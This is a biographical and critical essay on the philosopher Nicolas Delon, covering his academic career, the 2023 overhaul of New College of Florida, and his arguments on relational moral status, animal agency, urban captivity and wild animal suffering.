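# Nicolas Delon: his career and his work on the moral status of animals and artificial minds

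## Education, posts and teaching, from Paris to Charleston

Nicolas Delon is a French philosopher who works mainly on animal ethics. He teaches at the College of Charleston in South Carolina, where he was an associate professor in October 2026, according to the college's *Faculty and Staff Directory*. He taught at New College of Florida from 2018 to 2023, and sources often still describe him as a professor there, including Books and Ideas' *Nicolas Delon* (an author note for an online review) and a faculty page at New College itself.

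A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Agency, in the minimal sense that Delon uses, is the capacity to act flexibly on representations of one's goals. Delon thinks most animals have agency in this sense, though a thermostat does not. Philosophers disagree about whether sentience or agency gives a being its moral status. Some accept only sentience, arguing that nothing matters to a creature that feels nothing, so its blocked goals give nobody a reason to help. Others accept agency as well, arguing that a creature with goals has something at stake whether or not failure hurts. Delon held the first view until fairly recently. By 2023, when he recorded the podcast interview *Should non-sentient agents matter too?* for Sentientism, he held that sentience is enough for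 moral status but may not be required.

### Training in France

Delon first studied philosophy in his final year of school, as all French pupils then did. He told Céline Leboeuf in *Why Philosophy?* that he went on to study engineering science, missed philosophy, and switched to a humanities preparatory class, the usual route to France's most selective colleges. He entered one of them, the Ecole Normale Supérieure in Paris, in 2005 and stayed until 2010, majoring in philosophy and minoring in law.

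Delon took his degrees at the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. In 2008 he passed the agrégation in philosophy, the national competitive examination through which France recruits teachers, ranking 6th of the 40 candidates admitted. He finished a master's in philosophy in 2009 and another in comparative law, on the history of European legal thought, in 2010, according to his College of Charleston profile and CV, *Nicolas Delon*. He spent 2009–10 in New York as a non-degree graduate student at Columbia University, where he also had a teaching fellowship in the French department, according to the Center for the Humanities' *Nicolas Delon*.

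Delon's academic work on animals began with his master's thesis on the capabilities theory of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum holds that justice is about what individuals are really able to do and be, and she extends this idea to animals. In her view, a caged bird that feels no pain may still lack something it is owed, because it cannot fly. The theory gives weight to what animals do as well as what they feel. In the 2023 Sentientism interview, Delon still named Nussbaum as one of the writers who think agency adds something to the case for animals.

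From 2010 to 2013 Delon was a doctoral student and teaching fellow at the University of Picardie Jules Verne in Amiens. He spent March 2012 in Oxford as a visitor to the Maison Française and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. In *Pour une éthique animale descriptive*, Delon (2013) asks why people normally vaccinate their own sheep but not mouflons, which are wild sheep. He writes that they seem to do so because of their relation to their own sheep, at the expense of impartiality. This raises the questions of whether the preference is justified and whether the intuition behind it is stable. The paper deals with the second kind of question, which concerns how people actually judge the moral status of animals. It appeared in a journal issue on experimental philosophy, the branch of philosophy that tests such intuitions with the methods of psychology.

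After a year as a temporary lecturer at Aix-Marseille University, Delon received his doctorate from Paris 1 in 2014, with the jury's highest commendation. His thesis set out a relational theory of the moral status of animals. His supervisor, Sandra Laugier, had edited a 2012 volume on care, animals and the environment, to which Delon contributed a chapter on disability and animals. The ethics of care starts from ties of dependence between particular beings, so it suited his interest in sheep and mouflons.

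His philosophical reading had also shifted by then. He told Leboeuf that he first read a lot of Continental philosophy (the tradition of modern German and French thinkers) and came to analytic philosophy (the more argument-driven style dominant in English-speaking departments) only much later. He has been interested in Nietzsche since the early years and still publishes on him. In animal ethics, he credits the American philosopher Cora Diamond as an early influence.

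### New York and Chicago

Delon's first long appointment in the United States was in New York University's environmental studies department, where he was an assistant professor and faculty fellow attached to the Animal Studies Initiative from 2014 to 2017. According to NYU's *Animal Studies*, the programme has been active since 2010, and its undergraduate minor was among the first in the country and its master's degree among the first in the world. The field draws on many disciplines to study relations between humans and other animals, so a philosopher there works with colleagues who are likely to ask ecological or political questions about an animal first.

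In 2017–18 he was a Law and Philosophy Fellow at the University of Chicago Law School, where he worked with Nussbaum, on whom he had written his master's thesis. On January 22, 2018, he had a session of the school's *Law and Philosophy Workshop* to himself (University of Chicago Law School, 2018). By then he was looking for a permanent job, and a college in Florida was hiring.

### The post at New College

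The state legislature had provided New College of Florida with $5.4 million for the first year of a growth plan, and the college used the money to fill 15 faculty posts in a single round. The college's *Job Opening* (2017) advertised one of these posts, for a specialist in environmental ethics to start in fall 2018. The job was one of a cluster of appointments in sustainability, some to be shared between a discipline and the environmental studies programme, and the college asked for someone ready to teach in both.

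Delon got the post at New College of Florida. The college's report on the year's hiring, *President Donal O'Shea's Leadership Highlights*, puts his post in a small environmental group with that of Mark Paul, an economist. The other 13 posts were in the sciences, the arts and humanities, and international subjects. *New College welcomes new faculty* (New College of Florida, 2018) gives his title as assistant professor of philosophy and environmental studies. Because of this appointment, he was for a while called an "environmental ethicist". He already worked on animals before the appointment and has continued to do so.

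His courses reflected his joint role. They included Philosophy of Mind; Food, Animals, and the Environment; Environmental Ethics; The Good Life; and a course on climate change that combined philosophy, politics and economics. During the pandemic, New College of Florida's communications office interviewed him for *An environmental ethicist looks at coronavirus*. Delon talked about wild animals appearing in emptied streets and urban animals that might starve without tourists to feed them. In the Sentientism interview, he said students had told him that his animal ethics class changed their views, but he thought most of those changes would have happened without him.

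The trustees granted him tenure on March 15, 2022, and he became an associate professor. Four colleagues received tenure with him, including Peter Cook, a psychologist of animal cognition with whom he had written about arthropods. According to New College of Florida's *Approved Minutes for March 15, 2022* (2022), the trustee Garin Hoover cast the only vote against because he opposed tenure for college professors in general, and he said he had nothing against these five. New College of Florida (2022) listed Delon's courses in its announcement of the awards.

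### The overhaul of 2023

New College had hoped its growth plan would bring enrollment to 1,200, but it had only 669 students in fall 2022. On January 6, 2023, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, named six new trustees (Florida Governor's Office, *Governor Ron DeSantis Appoints Six to the New College of Florida*, 2023). They included Christopher Rufo, an activist known for his campaign against critical race theory, and Matthew Spalding, a dean at Hillsdale, a conservative private college in Michigan. A state board added a seventh trustee with similar views, which gave the newcomers a majority. On January 31, the trustees voted nine to three to dismiss the college's president, Patricia Okker, and soon replaced her with Richard Corcoran, a former Republican speaker of the Florida House.

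The people behind the change stated their aims publicly. DeSantis spoke of abolishing diversity offices, spending more on faculty salaries and tying the core curriculum to "the values of liberty and the Western tradition", in a statement quoted in the Hillsdale Collegian's *DeSantis appoints Spalding to board of Florida public college* (2023). The state's education commissioner, Manny Diaz Jr., hoped for "a Hillsdale of the south", according to The EDU Ledger's *DeSantis Appoints Six New Board Members to New College of Florida*. Rufo wanted a new core curriculum and restructured academic departments. Corcoran talked mostly about growth and about recruiting students and donors.

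Delon learned of the new trustees from an email, as everyone else did. He spoke during the public comment period of the board's online meeting on February 21, according to New College of Florida's *Minutes for February 21, 2023* (2023). That spring he described the situation to Molly Montgomery for *The Test Case*, her article in the magazine The Point. He was teaching political philosophy that semester, and his syllabus included Martin Luther King on nonviolent resistance, feminism and liberalism, and prison abolition. He said he took no side in class and presented the arguments he thought were good. He was no longer sure he would write the same syllabus under the new administration.

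He conceded more in that conversation than his later remarks might suggest. He told Montgomery that more classes on conservative thought would be good, and that the trustees should go ahead if they wanted more on Western civilization, provided that these courses did not replace what the college already did well. He agreed that New College had trouble attracting and keeping students, but he blamed the decrepit dorms, the food and the lack of mental health support, and saw no meaningful evidence that the teaching was at fault.

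By then, seven junior professors had tenure cases pending with positive recommendations, and Corcoran advised all seven to withdraw. The five who refused had all arrived in the same fall as Delon, and four of them had been hired through the same round of 15 posts.

The board took up their cases on April 26, 2023. Delon was one of some fifty people who spoke beforehand, most of them in favour of the candidates. The trustees then voted on the five separately and rejected each by six votes to four, according to New College of Florida's *Minutes for April 26, 2023* (2023). Matthew Lepinski, who chaired the faculty and held its seat on the board, resigned from both the board and the college at the end of the meeting. Delon was vice chair of the faculty, so the seat passed to him.

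Delon held the position for about three weeks. He had told Lepinski that he did not want to be the permanent chair, and the faculty quickly elected two co-chairs, whose term began on May 17. One of them, Amy Reid, a professor of French, took over the board seat. New College of Florida's *Minutes for June 1, 2023* (2024) list her as a trustee.

In *Interview with Professor Nicolas Delon, Vice Chair of Faculty*, published by the student newspaper The Catalyst, Delon said that "the New College that we love is about to die". He complained that the administration was changing the fall curriculum with or without the professors who would have to teach it, and was recruiting new colleagues without asking the existing ones. Searches already under way had stalled, and the college was losing candidates. He called the tenure denials mostly political, and said the trustees talked of ideological diversity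 but their actions showed they wanted "affirmative action for conservatives".

Corcoran had put a memo in each tenure candidate's file, recommending that the board postpone the decision or deny tenure. The text appears in *Political Interference and Academic Freedom in Florida's Public Higher Education System* (2023), a report by a committee of the American Association of University Professors, which campaigns for academic freedom and strongly opposed the takeover. Corcoran cited the change of administration, turnover on the board, uncertainty about what the college would need, and "a renewed focus" on becoming a more traditional liberal arts institution. None of these reasons concerns the candidates' teaching or research, and the last is close to Delon's charge about tenure. Corcoran told the faculty that there was no malice in the recommendation and that the five could apply again.

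Mark Bauerlein, one of the new trustees, gave another reason at the meeting. The five had applied in their fifth year instead of the standard sixth, and in his experience early tenure was very rare. Another trustee, Grace Keenan, answered that the cases looked numerous only because the college had hired 15 people at once, according to The Catalyst's *Board of Trustees shuts down faculty seeking tenure, community members*. Early tenure was also fairly common at New College. Professors told the AAUP committee that about a third of the faculty had historically applied in their fifth year. Delon himself had received tenure during his fourth year there, though he came with earlier service at NYU.

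The board's later votes partly support Bauerlein. In April 2024 it gave tenure to four of the five, so for them the refusal meant a year's delay. It rejected the fifth, Hugo Viera-Vargas, a historian of race and music in Puerto Rico, for a second time, by ten votes to two, according to New College of Florida's *Minutes for April 11, 2024* (2024). The board seems more likely to have wanted time and control over appointments than to have been set on removing everyone it had inherited. That does not justify the first round of votes, which went ahead, as Lepinski complained, without discussion of the merits of each case.

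Delon had also guessed that as much as a quarter of the faculty might resign within two years. Inside Higher Ed reported in the summer of 2023 that more than a third, 36 people, had left within about a year, although some of those departures were retirements and sabbaticals planned long before.

### Charleston

Delon moved to the College of Charleston in fall 2023. The Sentientism interview, recorded while he was still in Florida, mentions the new job but gives no reason for it. He did say in the interview that if the bills then before the legislature passed, higher education in Florida was "on a bad track" and the administration would gain more power over what he taught and how.

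When Delon moved to the College of Charleston, his title changed from associate professor to assistant professor. He still had that title in an April 2024 copy of the college's *Faculty and Staff Listing*, but has since become an associate professor again. His Charleston appointment is in philosophy alone. He continues to write in French and English, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a forthcoming article in each language and a 2026 book review. He has also been working on a book about animal agency and the structure of the moral community.

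### Work with people outside philosophy

Delon has written most of his papers alone, and some with another philosopher, Duncan Purves. A few projects were further from his usual work. In 2016, while at NYU, he and the environmental scholar Jennifer Jacquet published "The values behind calculating the value of trophy hunting" in the journal *Conservation Biology*, in reply to a study by Naidoo and colleagues from the same year. Trophy hunters pay to kill large wild animals, and some people defend the practice because it raises money for conservation and for local people. That money can be calculated, but whether the animal's death should count against it is an ethical question. The calculation is meaningful only once someone has answered that question, even if only by default.

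The following year he co-wrote *Animal Consciousness* with 18 others for the European Food Safety Authority, the agency that advises the European Union on risks in the food chain. The agency's work includes animal welfare, and rules meant to spare farm animals distress rest on the assumption that the animals are conscious. Delon then still believed that sentience was probably the only thing that mattered, so for him the evidence on consciousness bore directly on which animals have moral status.

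For his third collaboration, in 2022, Delon wrote the report *Social norms and eating animals* with Zoe Griffiths and Courtney Dillard for Mercy for Animals, which campaigns on behalf of farmed animals. A social norm is, roughly, a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they see others doing it and think others expect it of them. The report discusses how such norms help and hinder advocates. Delon had already published his own article on norms and farm animal protection in 2018.

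He explained in the Sentientism interview why the subject attracts him. He is not very confident that philosophy will change the world, and he thinks that working on people's attitudes is the wrong way to protect farmed animals. Someone can be convinced that factory farming is wrong and still eat like everyone around them. In his view, good attitudes lead to good behaviour only where norms, laws and other policies support them, and one person's diet has almost no effect on how much animals suffer. Being vegan still matters to him as part of what makes his life meaningful. He said that norms can be changed, though not easily, and that the same norms that now hinder better behaviour can be used to encourage it.

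## Moral status that depends on relations

A standard argument for animals compares some of them with humans who have similar mental capacities, such as infants and people with severe dementia. Anyone who would never experiment on those humans has to explain why it is acceptable to experiment on the animals. People who argue this way usually assume that only the individual's own characteristics count, and not its species or whose child it is. Delon calls this assumption moral intrinsicalism, the view that a being's moral status depends only on its intrinsic properties. His 2013 article on sheep and mouflons defines an intrinsic property as one that any exact duplicate of a thing would share. Sentience is therefore intrinsic, while being somebody's cat is extrinsic, because a duplicate of the cat might be a stray.

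*Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon 2015) starts from the different ways people treat mice with much the same capacities. They name and cherish pet mice, handle laboratory mice carefully until the experiment kills them, and destroy mice they regard as pests. Delon grants that this treatment is inconsistent, but he doubts that every difference in it is arbitrary. He does not dispute that capacities matter, and he grants that intrinsicalists have a good reason to distrust relations, since people have long used popularity, usefulness and group membership to exclude others. But he argues that some relations can be irrelevant without all of them being so.

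### Lincoln's pen

Delon's argument begins with a distinction between final and intrinsic value. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. It has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties. The Lund philosophers Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe in *A Distinction in Value* that the two traditionally seemed to be the same, because valuing a thing for its own sake seemed to mean valuing it for what it is in itself.

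Delon (2014), in *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, uses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to suggest that a thing's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, can depend on its extrinsic properties. People value the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation for its own sake, even if it writes badly, because of what Lincoln did with it. Another pen could match it in every internal respect, and no museum would want it. A banknote's value also depends on extrinsic properties, but people want it only for what it will buy.

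Some philosophers dispute this reading because they hold that value belongs to states of affairs, such as the pen's having played its part in history, and not to objects. That state of affairs includes the relation, so the example no longer separates final from intrinsic value. Delon mostly assumes that value belongs to objects instead. He reasons that people have obligations to animals and persons, and that a creature that counted only as part of a valuable state of affairs would have no moral status.

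### From value to status

The 2014 paper sets out the argument in four premises, which can be put like this:

1. Whatever has moral status has final value.
2. A thing's moral status depends on the same properties as its final value.
3. Final value can depend on extrinsic properties.
4. Some of the things whose final value depends on extrinsic properties also have moral status.

Delon concludes that the moral status of some beings depends partly on their extrinsic properties.

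Delon thinks that anything with moral status also has final value, since someone who spares a pig because of its moral status acts for the pig's sake and not the farmer's. But a thing can have final value without moral status. The *Mona Lisa* and Lincoln's pen have final value but no welfare, so people can damage them but cannot harm them, and owe them nothing. On this view, a relation is never enough by itself to give a thing moral status, because the thing must also be a creature for whom things can go better or worse.

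Delon's argument relies mainly on the claim that moral status and final value depend on the same properties. He defends it by treating obligations as fitting responses to whatever makes a thing valuable. A pig is valuable because it is sentient and has a rich emotional and social life, and those features also determine what harms it. The claim is plausible for the pig, but less so where the value comes from history. A horse that Lincoln had ridden would have a welfare and might have special value, but it is hard to see why anyone would owe it better care than another horse. Delon writes only that beings with moral status and this kind of final value "very likely" have a status that depends on extrinsic properties. He also denies that people can raise a thing's status just by revering it, as they might a sacred mountain. So he still needs an extrinsic property that clearly affects what people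 owe a creature, and he proposes vulnerability.

### Vulnerability

Delon uses "vulnerability" to mean a disposition that makes a being more likely to come to harm than a duplicate in different surroundings. A vase's fragility, by contrast, depends on what the vase is made of and stays the same wherever it stands. Delon treats disability similarly to vulnerability. An impairment has a physical basis in the body, but how far it disables someone depends on the facilities, rights and norms of their society.

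Delon needs a property like this to answer an objection from Jeff McMahan, the intrinsicalist he discusses most. McMahan accepts that relations create duties, as when a parent has reasons to look after her own child that other people lack. But moral status is supposed to give reasons to everyone, and McMahan argues that only intrinsic properties can do that. Vulnerability seems to be a counterexample. A toddler alone beside a busy road gives any passer-by a reason to act, and that reason comes from her situation as well as her capacities.

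Delon also thinks affection gives reasons to more people than McMahan allows. Someone who adopts a cat takes on duties to her that the neighbours do not share. But if he neglects her, he wrongs her, and Delon thinks the neighbours have reason to prevent this, or at least to blame him for it. They also have some obligation not to interfere with good care. Parents likewise depend on schools, health care and the law, so everyone has reason to support arrangements that let parents put their own children first. Delon limits this to partiality that people could endorse from an impartial standpoint, which excludes racial favouritism. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about vulnerability, because everyone also has some reason to let people keep their promises, yet few would conclude that a promise changes the recipient's moral status.

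### A sheep and a mouflon

Suppose a domestic sheep and a wild mouflon have the same capacities and catch the same pneumonia. The sheep depends on human care, while the mouflon has never depended on anyone. In the summer of 2011, Delon put a version of this case to the public in an online questionnaire. Each respondent read about one herd, in which an infection could kill up to three quarters of the animals and a harmless vaccine would prevent most of the deaths. In the sheep story, the state would compensate the farmers for any losses, so that money would not explain the answers. Of the 38 people who read about sheep, 36 said that the humans concerned had a duty to vaccinate, compared with 24 of the 33 who read about mouflons.

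The difference was statistically significant, but it only partly supported the idea Delon was testing. Clare Palmer, a philosopher who defends a relational view of animals, had appealed to an intuition that people have no duty to rescue wild animals that do not depend on them. Nearly three quarters of the respondents thought there was such a duty. Delon suggested that some may have blamed humans for the disease, or may not have thought of mouflons as very wild because the word *mouflon* looks like *mouton*. The sample was also small and well educated. A survey also cannot show that people are right to distinguish between the two animals.

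The 2014 and 2015 papers defend the distinction. On their account, both animals have moral status, and nobody may disregard the suffering of either. But the sheep is vulnerable in ways the mouflon is not, largely because breeders have kept farm animals dependent, so people owe it protection and care they do not owe the mouflon.

Delon's text supports the answer that the sheep and the mouflon differ in moral status, and not only in what people owe them. He writes that "status consists in certain obligations", and he treats the term as a placeholder for all the duties people have to a being. On this view, if people have different duties to the two animals, the animals have different statuses, and there is no further fact about which ranks higher. So he speaks of the "special status" of domesticated animals.

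The dispute is partly about the word "status", because an intrinsicalist can accept all of these duties and describe them differently. Mary Anne Warren, whose definition of moral status Delon adopts, says that many obligations rest on promises, relationships and past wrongs as well as on status. In her terms, the sheep and the mouflon could have the same status even though people owe the sheep more. An intrinsicalist could also say that both animals have the same claim to help when they need it, but the sheep needs it from people more often.

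A more substantial disagreement concerns what is good for each animal. Delon holds that living with people changes an animal's needs and expectations, and therefore its interests. *Relational nonhuman personhood* (Delon, 2023) gives the example of chimpanzees raised among humans, which, unlike wild chimpanzees, need some human community, such as a sanctuary, to flourish. He considers the objection that such a need is intrinsic whatever caused it, just as a pianist's skill belongs to the pianist even though a teacher produced it. Delon answers that an animal's flourishing cannot be separated from the conditions that shape it.

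His own test with duplicates weakens his argument here, at least partly. An exact copy of the hand-raised chimpanzee, placed in a forest, would presumably miss human company just as much, so the need looks intrinsic. But whether the chimpanzee can get that company, and how badly it will fare without it, depend on where it is. Vulnerability is therefore a better argument for extrinsic moral status than changed needs are.

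### Animals that nobody loves

A relational theory of moral status may seem to favor those who already have someone to protect them. If a cat gains status from the person who loves her, a stray appears to have less, and an animal that no human has ever met may have the least.

Delon replies in part that relations are only one component of status. A mouse in the kitchen remains sentient however disgusting the householder finds it, and Delon says that disgust, comfort and self-interest are not grounds for discounting an animal. The theory also often gives stronger claims to creatures that nobody cares for, because they tend to be more vulnerable. In the 2014 paper, Delon says that society should provide for all children, and "above all" for those without caring families.

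The same reasoning applies to farm animals, which depend on humans as much as pets do, so the theory is uncomfortable for people who love dogs and eat pigs. Delon's most extreme example is the Oncomouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to develop cancer, whose vulnerability is entirely deliberate. Wild animals can acquire claims in a similar way when people destroy their habitat, feed them or traffic in them.

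Beings with no ties to others remain a problem for Delon's theory. The problem had become more pressing by 2023, when he had extended the theory to personhood, which he treats as a kind of moral status that depends partly on belonging to a community. He can easily include hermits, because they grew up among other people and are still entangled in that community. If someone never had a place in a community but the goods of a person's life, including company, would be good for them, Delon argues that others owe them what they owe any person, though "for slightly different reasons". He also argues that personhood cannot depend on whom a society happens to recognise, because slaveholders could then have abolished the personhood of enslaved people by refusing to recognise it.

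This protects isolated beings, but mainly because of what would be good for them and hardly at all because of any relation they actually have. Delon can accept that, since his view has always included capacities. But it means relations explain why people owe more to some beings, and do much less to explain why an isolated being matters at all.

### The book on the moral community

According to his College of Charleston profile, Delon argues in his book project that directed duties bind the members of the moral community, that people owe such duties to many animals, and that the duties need not be reciprocal. A directed duty is owed to a particular being, so someone who fails in it wrongs that being as well as acting wrongly. People can wrong an infant even though she has no duties to anyone. If someone neglects a cat, other people can blame him for what he did to her, even though she cannot.

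In 2015 Delon treated duties to a being with moral status as duties owed to it, so that anyone who failed in them wronged it. In the 2023 article he distinguishes two levels of moral status. A being has basic moral status if people have duties to consider it for its own sake, even if failing in them does not wrong it. It has full moral status, which he calls personhood, if people owe it directed duties. Personhood does not require cleverness. Cats, pigs and chickens are plausible persons because they can flourish as members of a community with humans, and so are some raccoons and pigeons that live alongside people. Many wild animals are not, because they do better without humans. Personhood also does not give a being automatic priority. Delon says that a raccoon's distress matters more than his cat's claim to another hour of play.

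The mouflon's position is less clear in the 2023 article. On the 2015 view, a person who kicked the mouflon would wrong it, simply because it can suffer. On the 2023 definitions, people may be able to treat a wild animal with only basic status wrongly without wronging it. Yet Delon writes in the same article that nonpersons make claims on us, and he links claims to directed duties. In his Sentientism interview that year, he said that every sentient creature has at least basic moral status and that "maybe" this makes them persons. If it does, the mouflon is a person, and sharing a community with humans cannot be what separates persons from other animals.

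In the book, Delon also proposes that what people owe animals should reflect the animals' agency as well as their sentience, an idea not proposed in the 2014 and 2015 papers.

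## What animals do: meaning, captivity and responsibility

Delon's interest in agency grew out of papers he published from 2017 on, two of them with Duncan Purves, then a colleague at NYU. A recurring example in this work is a dog that was hit by a vehicle and left unconscious in the middle of a busy highway in Chile. A second dog wove through the traffic and dragged it to safety. An ethics concerned only with suffering would apply mainly to the injured dog, but Delon also asks whether the rescue gave the rescuer's life meaning and whether the rescuer deserves credit for it.

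### A rescue and a meaningful life

In *Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals*, Purves and Delon (2017) set two conditions for a meaningful life. The individual's life must contribute to something of final value, such as someone's deserved happiness, and one of the individual's intentional actions must cause that good or be part of it. An action can be part of the good when it is worth doing for itself, such as writing a great novel that nobody publishes.

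Purves and Delon aim the second condition at theories on which a life has meaning whenever the world is better for it. They imagine an heir who has spent his whole life in a vegetative state while his lawyers give away his money and save millions of people. If he died, the fortune would pass to a miserly brother and the giving would stop. These theories imply that the heir's life is profoundly meaningful. Purves and Delon think it is only useful, because none of the good comes from anything he does. They take the same view of the ape in an example from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, in which researchers repeatedly puncture the animal to make a life-saving serum.

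The Chilean dog seems to meet both conditions, since his companion's survival is good and he brought it about. Purves and Delon count behaviour as intentional if it is directed at a goal and results from the animal's perceptions, desires, memories and similar states. They cite New Caledonian crows that make tools from twigs and wire, and dolphins that wear sponges over their beaks, probably for protection while they search the sea floor for food. Raising young counts too, so on this theory a great many animals have some meaning in their lives.

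Many philosophers think meaning also requires an agent to be able to step back from its motives and ask whether it has good reason to act on them, which animals probably cannot do. Purves and Delon answer with the case of Janice, who hears a cry in a dark alley, runs towards it and pulls a drowning child out of a pond without thinking. If she had reflected, she would have chosen something less risky. Her rescue is surely no less meaningful because she didn't reflect. She perceived the child as someone to be saved and acted on that perception, and a dog could perceive his companion in the same way.

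The case shows that an agent need not reflect at the time. It does not quite show that the ability to reflect is unnecessary, since Janice has that ability and could endorse her rescue later. Purves and Delon further reply that a demanding theory would also deny meaning to the lives of young children and of some people with cognitive disabilities.

Purves and Delon have more trouble with accidents. Suppose a man at Ford's Theatre had stood up to find the toilet and stopped the bullet meant for Lincoln. He would have acted intentionally and done great good, yet his life would hardly be more meaningful for it. Purves and Delon conclude that the agent must also put in effort "of the right kind", but they say little about what kind that is. The Chilean dog easily meets this condition, because the dragging took effort and led directly to the rescue. Their example of Traveller, General Robert E.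 Lee's horse, is less convincing. They say that Traveller had a particularly meaningful life because he helped shape history and contributed to human flourishing. He worked hard, but his work served a Confederate general. A footnote in the paper allows for "anti-meaningful" lives, which contribute to bad things, and Traveller's may be one of them.

If meaning is part of well-being, factory farms harm animals beyond causing them pain, because confinement leaves them almost nothing worthwhile to do. Purves and Delon do not defend the premise that meaning is part of well-being, and they acknowledge that it is false on theories that equate well-being with pleasure or with getting what one wants. But they add that people treat animals worse when they think animals' lives are meaningless, which would matter on any theory of well-being.

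### Captive without a cage

In his papers on captivity, Delon tries to explain what the rescuer would have lost if someone had kept him all his life in a comfortable kennel, well fed and free of pain. He starts from the philosopher Lori Gruen's definition in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011). A captive is confined, under someone's control, and reliant on whoever controls it for its basic needs. Gruen limits the definition to normally functioning adults to exclude children, but Delon drops this restriction and accepts that children are captives.

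The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty because they cannot reflect on their desires or revise their own idea of a good life. In *Animal Capabilities and Freedom in the City*, Delon (2021) argues that freedom could still matter to them for two reasons. First, freedom is a means to goods that nobody can fully list in advance, so a keeper cannot supply them all. Second, choosing where to go, what to do and with whom is itself part of a good life for an agent, and the kennelled dog would lack that choice even if his keeper brought him everything he might have found for himself.

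Cochrane could accept the first reason without giving up his view. The second is more distinctive, but Delon mostly assumes it here. He says at the outset that he will assume sentient animals have a morally significant interest in controlling what they do.

He then extends the idea of captivity to animals that nobody has locked up. The mountain lion P-22 crossed highways to reach Griffith Park in Los Angeles, and could not look for a mate without risking the roads again. Officials tag and monitor such animals, and decide whether to kill them. Street pigeons can fly wherever they like, but they depend on human food, and cities use spikes, poison and feeding bans to control them. Delon calls this condition pervasive captivity and finds it even in nature reserves, which have boundaries and managers. He had earlier held that dependence increases what people owe an animal, and here he also treats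 it as a loss to the animal.

Delon argues that these animals can be captive even though many came to the city by themselves and do well there. Chicago's coyotes, for example, avoid people but survive better and live at higher densities than they otherwise would. He gives two reasons not to treat this success as evidence against captivity. First, observers see only the species that adapted and miss those that disappeared. Second, an animal may have come to prefer city life because it had no decent alternative, as hostages sometimes become attached to their captors. In an interview quoted by The Animal Turn (2022), a podcast about animals, he said the move may at first have been "a good bargain", with warmth, safety and free food. He thinks the arrangement becomes captivity when habitat loss and reliance on people leave the animals with few other options.

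How few is too few depends on the comparison. Delon suggests looking at how the nearest similar population lived before the city grew, which works well for P-22. It does not work for street pigeons, which never really lived in the wild, so for them he uses the minimum that justice requires instead. By that standard, "captive" begins to mean little more than "badly off because of people", whether or not the animals are confined. Delon admits that his verdict is counterintuitive and grants that captivity need not be harmful or unjust overall.

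His recommendations do not depend much on the word. He wants crossings and underpasses for animals like P-22, and city parks that work as habitats as well as places for people. He does not propose sending urban animals back to the country. Dogs are a useful comparison because breeding has made them permanently dependent on people, yet owners can still give them more or less freedom.

### Suffering that nobody causes

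Wild animals beyond human control still starve, fall ill and get eaten. Most young in fast-breeding species die early. In one study of common wall lizards, only 48 of 194 reached sexual maturity. Anyone who is glad that the Chilean dog saved his companion might think that people should rescue wild animals too, on a much larger scale.

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) concede that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it wherever it occurs, and that people should intervene in nature if they can be confident of not making things worse. But Delon and Purves deny that anyone can have that confidence about large interventions.

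Their argument relies on how ecosystems change. An ecosystem can absorb disturbances for a long time and then shift abruptly into a different state, with different numbers of animals living and dying in different ways. Its history partly determines when it shifts and into what state. It can absorb more disturbance if several species play the same ecological role, because one can fill in for another. Large interventions tend to remove these overlapping species. Climate change makes prediction even harder, because its course depends on what people decide to do over the coming century.

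Delon and Purves apply this to two proposals that use gene drives, which spread an edited gene through a sexually reproducing population. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen suggests making fast-breeding animals less fertile, so that fewer are born only to die. Delon and Purves object that these species rely on large broods to recover from disease and habitat loss, and that their predators might go hungry. Johannsen's remedy is to engineer plants that predators can eat, but these could crowd out native plants, and the predators might keep hunting anyway, as well-fed cats do. David Pearce, who advocates using technology to abolish suffering, would edit predators' genes to turn them into herbivores, which might then compete with their former prey for food. A second gene drive could overwrite the first, but it might not reverse the changes to the ecosystem in the meantime.

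Delon and Purves conclude that such interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it, but they have shown only that we don't know the odds. That is still enough to rule out the interventions if we should intervene only when we are confident that we won't make things worse. They accept that the same reasoning may count against many conservation projects, at least as ways of reducing suffering, although people might still justify those projects by the value of species or healthy ecosystems.

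Defenders of intervention reply that the title is overstated. Faria (2023), in *Tractability*, argues that calling an intervention infeasible means only that people cannot achieve it with present knowledge, and that this is at best partly true because low-impact interventions already exist. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) proposes a precautionary form of intervention that takes the ecological risks seriously.

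The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Delon and Purves don't object to freeing a deer from a fence, and they would presumably approve of pulling a dog off a highway. They also recommend starting with small experiments and adjusting as the results come in. They object that small measures do little about a global problem. But a problem can be tractable in the ordinary sense if extra effort reliably helps some of those affected, even if nobody can solve all of it. By that standard, Faria has the stronger argument about small interventions, but the case against gene drives still holds.

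In a 2021 commentary on Johannsen's book *Wild Animal Ethics*, Delon raised a different concern, that the book largely overlooks agency and freedom. Johannsen prefers whichever intervention restricts animals' liberty least for a given reduction in harm, but Delon thinks Johannsen still focuses mainly on welfare. This concern would remain even if ecologists could predict every effect of an intervention, because a wolf genetically edited to graze might live without pain but would no longer do much of what wolves do.

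### Whether the dog deserves praise

An agent is not necessarily a moral agent, meaning one that others can hold morally responsible. Dogs playing in a park follow rules of a sort. An owner may scold a dog that bites, but the owner is to blame. The Chilean dog is a harder case, because he seems to have done the right thing for a good reason.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that some animals, such as this rescuer, are moral subjects, which act for moral reasons without being responsible for what they do. Their reasons take the form of emotions. Roughly, an emotion is moral if it fits a situation only when some moral claim is true. The rescuer's distress fits only if it is bad that his companion is lying in the road. He need not be able to think "this is bad", to examine his distress or to control it. A moral agent, by contrast, understands what it is doing and how to evaluate the consequences.

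Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, argues that this middle position is hard to hold, because either some animals are morally responsible or they act for moral reasons only in a weaker sense than Rowlands intends.

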